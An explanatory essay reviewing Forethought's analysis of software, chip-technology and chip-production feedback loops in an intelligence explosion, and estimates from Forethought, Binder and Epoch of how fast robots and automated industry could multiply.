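# Forethought's three types of intelligence explosion and the timescale of an industrial explosion

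## What are the three feedback loops, and would each one speed up?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. He expected this process to leave human intelligence far behind.

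Discussions of the idea now focus on two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, though researchers have not agreed on a numerical threshold for it. The time between the two would depend a good deal on which parts of AI development AI systems take over, and on how long an improvement in each part takes to feed back into the next.

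In the classic account of an intelligence explosion, AI rewrites AI software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, adds two loops that run through hardware. It compares improvements in software and hardware using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A developer can double effective compute by buying twice as many chips or by finding an algorithm that gets the same result from half the calculation. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had estimated that effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think a thousandfold increase had been enough for a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models.

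### Three loops and three kinds of explosion

The software loop covers everything except computing hardware: training algorithms, data, and the techniques that get more out of a model after its main training. Its central example is an AI lab in which AI does all the research and engineering. The chip technology loop makes each chip better. AI would do all the research and design work at NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories would then produce more computing power. The chip production loop makes more chips. In its complete form, robots would do all the labour, from mining and transporting the raw materials to building and running the chip factories (fabs). The extra chips would then run AI that designs better robots.

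Davidson and colleagues call the choice of three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary. The chip technology loop, for example, includes some very different activities. A fab can often start printing a new NVIDIA design immediately, whereas ASML's research takes effect only after new machines are built and installed.

One cycle of the software loop takes about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model, although fine-tuning and other work on a finished model takes much less. A new chip technology takes many months, because manufacturers have to fit it into their fabs and then print chips in quantity. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months, which suggests that printing as many chips of a new design as already exist would take roughly a year. New fabs take years. Eighteen months later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*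 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a large group that includes Davidson, gave a similar ranking. It put training runs at three months or more and said that hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Its hardware timescale is longer than Forethought's for chip technology, though it combines design and construction.

Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI labs can observe their own workflows and generate the training data they need. Chip research, as Forethought defines it, is also desk work, but its tasks vary more, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that are not AI labs, and checking a result requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been slow. Events so far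 fit the first step. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

Earlier loops would keep running when later ones start, and better chips would make room for new software designed to suit them. The software loop alone could drive a software explosion, software and chip technology together could drive an AI-technology explosion, and all three loops could drive a full-stack explosion. The authors expect the software explosion to be the most sudden and the full-stack explosion the least. Adding a loop can only make progress faster, but this ranking compares a world in which software alone was enough with one in which it fell short and AI had to wait for new chips or new fabs.

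Whoever owns the existing AI chips and the best algorithms would control a software explosion. That control would most likely be in the United States, and perhaps within one company. An AI-technology explosion would also give influence to the owners of the chip supply chain in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would spread control to the owners of mines, construction firms and power plants, and might favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

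### What makes a loop accelerate

A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. Progress jumps to a faster pace when AI takes over the work, and may then accelerate further or slow down. Which happens depends on r, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill define in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. They use cumulative input because a technology builds on all the effort that has gone into it so far. Two hundred people working for a year supply twice the input of one hundred people over the same period.

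Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. That adds 2 units, so input grows by 1 per cent. Now let input reach 400. If output has doubled to 40, r is 1. The reinvested tenth is then 4 units, so input again grows by 1 per cent and growth stays exponential. If output has tripled to 60 (an r of about 1.6), 6 units go back in and growth rises to 1.5 per cent. If output has reached only 30 (an r of about 0.6), 3 units go back in and growth falls to 0.75 per cent.

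Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calculated how long successive doublings of AI software would take if the first took a month. With r at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r at 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even with r at 0.7, when progress slows, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, starting from AI that can already do all AI research. That is perhaps comparable with the recent yearly gain from software and hardware combined. Under Forethought's definition, a large initial jump could count as an intelligence explosion without any later acceleration.

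The equations behind r treat the loop as continuous, and with r above 1 they send output to infinity by a definite date, which nobody expects literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that even the mathematical result depends on ignoring the generation time, which is the time one trip round the loop takes. If the loop runs in separate trips, output can reach infinity by a definite date only if the length of each trip shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If a training run always takes at least some minimum time, growth may still outpace every exponential, but output won't reach infinity by any date. An r above 1 therefore suggests that doublings will come sooner and sooner for a time, but doesn't show how long that will last.

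### How large is r?

The most careful estimate for software comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which starts from a single well-measured case. Epoch compared growth in the efficiency of image-recognition training with growth in the number of researchers, and found an r of about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted that figure in five ways.

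| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of image-recognition training | 1.4 |
| Up, because efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Up, for fine-tuning, prompting and other work after the main training | 4 |
| Down, because computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Down, because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
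| Down, because returns decline as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The result is a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The upward adjustments multiply the starting figure by about three and the downward ones remove the gain, so the final number is near 1.4 more because the adjustments cancel than because it was measured. The first adjustment, a factor of 2, matters most. Davidson and Houlden chose it as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without it, r would fall below 1. Some allowance of this kind still seems right, because efficiency and capability have different effects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models them separately, with efficiency letting the same chips supply more AI research and capability shrinking the share of tasks that only humans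 can do.

Davidson and Houlden calculate r from three parameters, as r = λα/β. The first, λ, measures how well research effort adds up when many researchers work in parallel and duplicate one another's work. The second, α, is the weight of thinking, relative to computing power for experiments, in producing progress. The third, β, measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Their median values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25, which give r = 1.2. In the same model, each doubling of software takes 2 to the power λα(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 97 per cent as long at the median values. The central estimate therefore implies very gentle acceleration, which turns into deceleration after training efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because r falls as software approaches its limits.

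Estimates for other fields vary widely. Epoch's central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with linear programming at 1.1. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill more recently found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, but add that the data are limited and the modelling assumptions stylised.

A harder problem is that all these histories come from years in which computing power grew along with the number of researchers, whereas in a pure software explosion only the number of researchers would grow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thinking can substitute for extra computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so the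 loop could continue. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two became strong complements, and more thinking without more chips achieved little. Davidson and Houlden assume a middle case. We don't yet know how much small experiments reveal about large models, so an r of 1.2 for software is compatible with a loop that stalls early.

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from the history of computing hardware, where each doubling of all research inputs yielded about five doublings of calculation per dollar. They assume that cognitive labour makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, which lowers r to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips let developers both run more copies of an AI and train a more capable one. They reduce this to about 4 because easy improvements will be scarcer by the time AI does the research. Finally, they lower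 it by an unspecified amount because some experts think the present chip paradigm is close to its fundamental limits.

Estimating r for chip production doesn't require historical data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, which gives an r of 1. If the robots, or the AI on the additional chips, improve robot technology at all, r rises above 1. Scarce raw materials would lower r, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The authors call the result robustly above 1. But the argument starts exactly at the threshold, so it holds only if robots can reproduce everything that production requires, including the energy supply and the machines that make the machines.

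### The odds of acceleration

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that a loop would accelerate on its own at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. They put it at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three. In these estimates they set aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and they accept that the overall chances are lower.

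The combined figures are more cautious than they look. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be about 82 per cent for the first two and about 96 per cent for all three. Even these percentages understate the chance that the combined loops accelerate, because Forethought adds their r values together. If a doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency 0.6 times and chip quality 0.6 times, effective compute doubles 1.2 times, so progress accelerates even though neither loop would accelerate alone.

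Correlation between the loops lowers the estimates. If more computing power fails to yield more intelligence, both hardware loops weaken. If more intelligence does little for research, because experiments or other non-cognitive steps limit its speed, all three loops weaken. The correlation also makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely. The theory of combined loops is also at an early stage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a model with separate software, hardware and data research as future work.

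The 65 per cent chance of acceleration for chip technology seems low for an r of about 4. Davidson and Houlden later raised the software figure to about 60 per cent by spreading their probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between r values of 0.4 and 3.6; 58 per cent of that range lies above 1. The same threefold margin around 4 would run from 1.3 to 12, making acceleration certain. The 65 per cent must therefore reflect doubts about the calculation itself, and there are reasons for them. The final reduction to r is unquantified and could be large. Eth and Davidson note that the historical figure for research includes gains that came partly from factory workers' growing experience and from economies of scale, and that much of the growth in research spending paid for costlier experiments, which AI researchers could not simply replace. The doubling from 3 to 6 also assumes that more computing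 power makes AI more intelligent. Without that doubling, r is about 2 before the final reduction, which makes 65 per cent much less puzzling.

### The room before physical limits

No loop can accelerate forever, and how much an explosion could achieve depends on how far away the limits are. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude through software, 6 through chip technology and 5 through chip production, or 14 through chip production if industry could capture all the energy the sun emits. A software explosion could then raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, an AI-technology explosion by 18, and a full-stack explosion by 23, or 32 with all the sun's energy. If a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes three orders of magnitude, software alone would allow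 about four more.

The software figure has two parts. The first is the 5 orders of magnitude that software must improve to learn as efficiently as a person. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 elementary calculations during a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumed in March 2025 that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29. The second part is the room for improvement beyond the brain's efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden put at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The midpoint of the total is 12. Davidson and Houlden estimated the second part by listing possible gains over the brain and multiplying them. People take in little data for the size of their brains, and training software on more might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. People also spend few hours on relevant study, rarely see ideal teaching material, and must coordinate through slow speech, and their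 brains have biological constraints that software doesn't. The full product came to as much as 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because they might have counted some gains twice.

In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson explained that he had interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess how big each would be. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the model.

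The chip technology figure is better supported, because it is based on a law of physics. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. If each calculation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10^13 achieved in 2025. Only about 2 of those orders of magnitude are possible within the current chip paradigm, and the rest would require new kinds of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow further gains.

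The limit on chip production is energy. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, a share that Forethought thinks could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying these two increases gives the 5 orders of magnitude, and solar collectors in space would add 9 more. Forethought published all these limits in a rough research note, and it has less confidence than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The energy arithmetic is the least doubtful part, but using that much energy would require an industrial build-out thousands of times the size of today's power system.

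## How fast could robots and factories multiply?

The chip production loop depends on robots that can build fabs, power stations and more robots. These robots could expand the rest of industry too. In an industrial explosion, automated factories build more and better automated factories, and growth in physical output accelerates. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast this could happen. Davidson and Hadshar published it as a rough research note to get feedback, and readers gave them a good deal.

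Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion, because physical tasks vary more than AI research does and data on how people perform them cost more to collect. They also expect it to be slower at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. They estimate a doubling time of about two years for AI chips, but a reader pointed out that the trend since 2008 suggests four or five years, and one of the authors agreed. If so, only software clearly improves faster than robots.

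Delays also suggest that robots and factories would multiply more slowly than AI systems. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build a million of them. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People doing manual jobs might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. AI could also redesign how whole factories operate and coordinate large projects. This stage could begin early because it doesn't require better robots.

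Robots and other machines then replace the human workers. A network of factories would reproduce as a whole by making parts for the machines that make the parts, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the early robots may be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later robots could take other forms.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are generally quicker to build because they have more surface for their volume and can absorb material faster. Bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than animals. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill called the last two stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". One of the note's authors also accepted that small-scale biotechnology belongs in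 the last stage, and that industry might skip the robot stage.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction of human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, as better planning brings ordinary firms up to the level of the top ones.
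- The manual workforce doubles, as people whose office jobs AI has taken move into physical work.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. The gains for workers and firms probably overlap, since top firms owe part of their lead to better staff. One reader thought the total was too high, because metal and chemical plants already run day and night and would gain little from better instructions, and because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, which makes a doubling of the workforce unlikely outside rich countries. David Manheim argued that it could be too low, because the best workers may be much further ahead of the average than a bell curve implies. In either case the gain happens only once, because the supply of people to direct is limited.

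### The first doubling of robots

Robots have no such limit if they can build more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology but with cheap, abundant AI to run the machines.

One estimate compares the value of factories with the value they produce. In 2022 US manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 / 2.6). This estimate is too short because it omits construction time, which is often more than a year for complex factories, and human labour, which accounts for roughly half the cost of producing capital. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories around the clock would more than make up for the labour cost. They also expect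 superhuman management to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings it to a year or less.

The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as many hours, and under expert AI direction it might be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000 it repays its cost in 100,000 / 240,000 of a year, or five months. (The note prints both ratios upside down and gives the manufacturing figures in billions, but the results are unaffected.)

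Five months is too short, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. Manufacturers might spread that cost over ten years. If robots doubled every year, manufacturers would have to recover the cost of new factories within one year, and the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. With a two-year doubling it would rise fivefold. Even if the entire $100,000 were factory cost, the robot would then cost $500,000 and do $480,000 of work in the two years, which would nearly cover its price. Faster construction would also cost more, since factories now take one to two years to build and a five-month doubling would require builders to finish them in weeks. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour shortens it, perhaps by half, because people's cognitive work may make up half the cost of building a robot.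 The result is about a year or less, though Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight.

The paper's main text puts the first doubling "on the order of a year", but the appendix with the calculations concludes "a few years". Most of the considerations just before that conclusion favour a shorter time, because people would help build the first robots and manufacturers could convert existing factories before they needed new ones. Only the historical comparison is slower, with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubling about every two years. A better reason for the longer figure came up in the online discussion, where one of the authors noted that the calculations assume society reinvests everything it produces. At today's rate of about 20 per cent, each doubling would take five times as long.

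Another reader tried a method that doesn't use prices. Producing a kilogram of industrial equipment takes about 100 million joules, and equipment typically handles between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram. Dividing the energy by the power suggests that equipment could process enough energy to reproduce its own mass in about four months to three years. A year is well within that range, but the range is wide.

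### How quickly would growth accelerate?

The number of robots would keep doubling at the same pace if robot technology didn't improve, but the growth rate would double if robots became twice as easy to make. To judge how soon that might happen, Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it industry has made. Reliable data on robots don't exist, so they use figures from other sectors.

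| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware industries | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, from an investment firm that gives no raw data | 1 |

Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy are based on cumulative research spending instead of units produced, so applying them to robots assumes that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

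Davidson and Hadshar give no timetable, so the following schedule is our own calculation. It starts with a doubling time of one year and, based on the figure for the whole economy, doubles the growth rate after every three doublings.

| Doublings | Time for each | Years elapsed at the end | Robots, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3 | 8 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 |
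| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 |
| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.63 | 4,096 |
| 13 to 15 | 3.3 weeks | 5.81 | about 33,000 |
| 16 to 18 | 11 days | 5.91 | about 260,000 |
| 19 to 21 | 6 days | 5.95 | about 2.1 million |

Three years pass before robots have multiplied tenfold, and doubling times fall to about a week just before year 6. This timing depends heavily on the experience curve. Week-long doublings would arrive just before year 2 if the growth rate doubled with every doubling of robots, and just before year 10 if it took five doublings of robots to double the growth rate. If the first doubling took two years, all these dates would be twice as late.

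The schedule corresponds to an r of about 1.3 for robot production, so mathematically, production becomes infinite at the end of year 6. Ord's objection about generation times is especially strong for factories, because the later rows of the table require builders to finish a whole generation of factories in weeks and then in days.

Readers also asked whether superintelligence would learn faster from experience than people do. One author thought it would, but expected a one-time gain. If superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot built, industry would reach a given doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion and then continue along the same curve. A reader replied that human engineers might stop improving at a point where a superintelligence wouldn't, in which case the gap between them would keep widening.

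### The maximum speed

Davidson and Hadshar use biological doubling times to estimate how fast robot populations could eventually double. Some bacteria double within hours but are too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in warm conditions they grow from egg to adult in seven days. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population could double in little more than a day. Rat populations, a more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could double.

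A reader objected that biology shows what is possible but doesn't set the limit, just as a cheetah's speed isn't the maximum speed of a machine. One author conceded that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but added that the true limit could also be slower than biology, because fruit flies may be unable to build the machines an economy needs.

The reader who had compared energy with power also pointed out that most animals eat compounds that other organisms have already made, so they use only about a million joules per kilogram of new tissue, roughly a hundredth of what industry uses per kilogram of equipment. An author replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. The reader agreed that duckweed grows fast, but noted that it takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, while industry has to break up and purify rock. Biological growth rates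 are therefore weaker evidence for metal machines than for the biotechnology that might replace them.

Smaller machines may multiply faster, even without nanotechnology. An engineer modelled a machine shop that builds copies of itself and calculated that it would double in about five weeks if all its equipment were a fifth of normal size, because most industrial processes run faster at smaller scales.

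The number of robots might reach the Earth's limit before technology got that far. Davidson and Hadshar think energy sets this limit. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Five per cent of that is 10^16 watts, enough to run 10^14 robots if each used about 100 watts, as a human body does. Companies have built fewer than 10^5 humanoid robots so far, which leaves room for nine orders of magnitude of growth. Extending experience curves over that range would cut a one-year doubling time to a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on moderate ones. On the most aggressive assumptions it falls below a second, which is a good reason not to trust extrapolation over so wide a range.

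The nine orders of magnitude also come from counting only humanoid robots, which are rare today, unlike factories, machines and infrastructure. Davidson and Hadshar name these other types of capital as a big uncertainty, because one that improves slowly and has no substitute could hold back everything else. If a tenth of the cost of a complete set of industrial equipment never fell, the growth rate could rise at most tenfold, and a one-year doubling time could fall only to about five weeks, however cheap the rest became. Solar power on Earth would allow industry to grow by a factor of 3,000. If industry grew that much and followed the curve for the whole economy, its doubling time would fall about fourteenfold, to 25 days. Doublings every few weeks therefore require much weaker assumptions than doublings every few days.

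### An estimate from the accounts of industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated the starting speed in much more detail in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, the entry for aluminium smelting includes electricity and ore, and the entry for aircraft includes aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) says that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

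From these tables Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything it makes. Imagine an economy that produces only machines. If 100 machines build 90 new ones in a year while 10 wear out, the stock grows by 80 per cent. With hundreds of products the mix matters too, because extra steel is useless without the machinery to shape it. In the best mix every industry grows at the same rate g, and

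x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry, Ax is the material that production uses up, and Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. B gives the stock of equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so growing at rate g requires gBx of new equipment. Every industry can have positive output at only one value of g, which is the maximum growth rate.

Binder removes human labour from the tables and adds robots and computing in its place. His central case uses a robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost continuously, replacing about four full-time workers. He uses an estimate that 10^15 calculations per second would match a human brain, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. He holds all other technology fixed. The growth rate then depends mostly on how many hours factories run.

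| How intensively factories run | Doubling time if labour were free (years) | With robot and computing costs | With those costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock with realistic downtime ("emergency") | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week with no downtime | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

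Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. His central figure is the doubling time of 0.88 years at emergency utilisation, which corresponds to a growth rate of 0.79 a year. Tables for most of the other rich countries he checked give similar results. With free labour and present operating hours, their doubling times range from about 1.0 years in Finland and France to 1.8 in Germany.

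A robot in Binder's model pays for itself in six weeks, compared with five months in Forethought's calculation, mainly because Binder assumes a cheaper robot. Yet the economy in his model takes almost a year to double. Robots make up only 1.4 per cent of its output, while construction makes up about 20 per cent and machinery 17 per cent, compared with 5 and 1 per cent in the US economy today. A robot's payback time is therefore a poor guide to how fast industry can grow, and Davidson and Hadshar were right to rely more on the value of factories.

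The costs of automation still matter. Binder writes in the shorter article that a tenfold increase would not slow growth significantly, but in his table it lengthens the central doubling time from about 11 months to 18. In a reply to a reader, he accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expected them to fall quickly. Consumption also slows growth. If people consumed half of all output, the economy would double about every 20 months.

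Binder's and Forethought's estimates agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison between factories and their output, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his drafts. Both methods also use US data about capital and production. Binder's main contribution is to follow the whole supply chain, including the mines, power stations and buildings that a manufacturing-only figure omits.

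Binder's rate also describes an economy already arranged for growth, unlike today's. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who shared it on an online forum, objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, since Binder's calculation assumes full automation from the start. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

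### Faster growth with existing methods

Companies chose today's production methods because workers are expensive and capital is cheap. Full automation would make labor cheap and capital expensive, and Binder expects growth to be considerably faster once industry adapts. In the third part of his series, he estimates doubling times of four to eight months, assuming industry uses only production methods that exist now or existed in the past.

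He has the most confidence in eliminating spending on things that only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Another change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so almost all of that machine's work comes after the economy has grown too large for it to matter. Factories could also use more labour and less machinery, because the robots and computing that replace human workers would cost only about 8 per cent of those workers' wages.

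Better management may contribute much less than Forethought assumed for its first stage. The 90th-percentile plant in a typical manufacturing industry produces about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. The comparison is imperfect because he measures output against all inputs, including machines and materials, but it still casts doubt on the threefold gain from better-run firms, and therefore on the tenfold total.

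Binder also considers older production methods. Since 1947 American industry has saved labour by installing more machinery, and the fastest it could grow with free labour has more than halved. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may tie up less capital per ton than a 2017 mill with five, which would make it the better choice when labour costs almost nothing. The economy doubles in about seven months when Binder removes spending on human needs and lets his model choose the cheapest method from five years, but only for goods he can compare in physical units. With a wider range of goods, better management and less durable equipment, it doubles in four and a half to five months. These figures include short construction delays. The faster ones are less certain because Anthropic's model Claude estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made, without measurements to support the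 estimates.

None of this involves new inventions, which would make the experience curves apply again. If the schedule above began with a doubling time of four to eight months instead of a year, week-long doublings would arrive after roughly two to four years instead of six. That may be too fast, because some of the savings from adapting production would be counted again in the experience curve.

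## What could hold back robots and chip factories?

The estimates so far mostly describe an economy that already has the right mix of factories. Denain and Rivière (2026) start from the existing robot industry in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI. They estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable. Manufacturers built about 81,000 of them in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms is 570,000 a year and takes about eight years to double.

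### Robot factories and their parts

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would first have to build factories. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and China could probably build a robot factory in six to nine months at best. Most Western countries need two years or more, although converting a car plant takes six to ten months. Building 10 million humanoids a year would take a manageable number of factories, about 20 the size of Tesla's in Texas, with perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

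Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. A fairly simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and the world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either figure caps output at 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 level, even if no other industry got any reducers. Torque sensors would run out at 1.25 million humanoids. Dexterous hands would lower the cap, since Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. But reducers don't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking, and Chinese firms are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière think production of reducers could grow 10 to 30 times after a demand shock.

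They conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Wartime production booms suggest a higher range of 10 to 30 million, but that range doesn't account for the supply of reducers.

Reaching 5 to 10 million would mean output had doubled about every seven months since 2025, faster than Forethought's first doubling of about a year. The robot industry can grow this fast because it is so small that the existing economy can easily supply its steel, batteries and workers. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, and assume that human engineers and managers run production. Both assumptions make their figures too low if AI takes over that work, though mainly after the first few waves of factories.

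### Delays, metals and fuel

Once there are many robots, mines and power stations have to grow along with them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much various obstacles would slow a fully automated economy that uses today's technology. Each row of the table also includes the obstacles from the rows above it.

| Obstacle added | Growth rate per year, factories running around the clock with realistic downtime | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time with no downtime (years) |
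|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and computing costs only | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Delays matter because the economy keeps growing while a project is under way. If new equipment takes τ years to come into use, the economy will by then be larger by a factor of e^(gτ), so industry has to start that much more equipment now. The growth equation becomes

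x = Ax + Dx + g e^(gτ) Bx

At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a delay of half a year raises the amount of new equipment needed by about a third. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for everything else. Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay is only about half the construction time, so his six-month figure implies a project that takes a year. Robot crews might finish in three to six months. Even if buildings took four years to finish, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.49, and the economy would still double in about 1.4 years.

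Scarce metals have even less effect. Mining makes up about 4 per cent of the supply chain for investment, and iron, the most important metal, is plentiful. Copper is the main concern. Ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. In an economy twice the present size, miners would use ore containing 0.37 per cent, and each ton of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment as it does now. At ten times the present size, the ore would contain 0.15 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors would have to be somewhat larger and cables somewhat thicker. Binder estimates that scarcer metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

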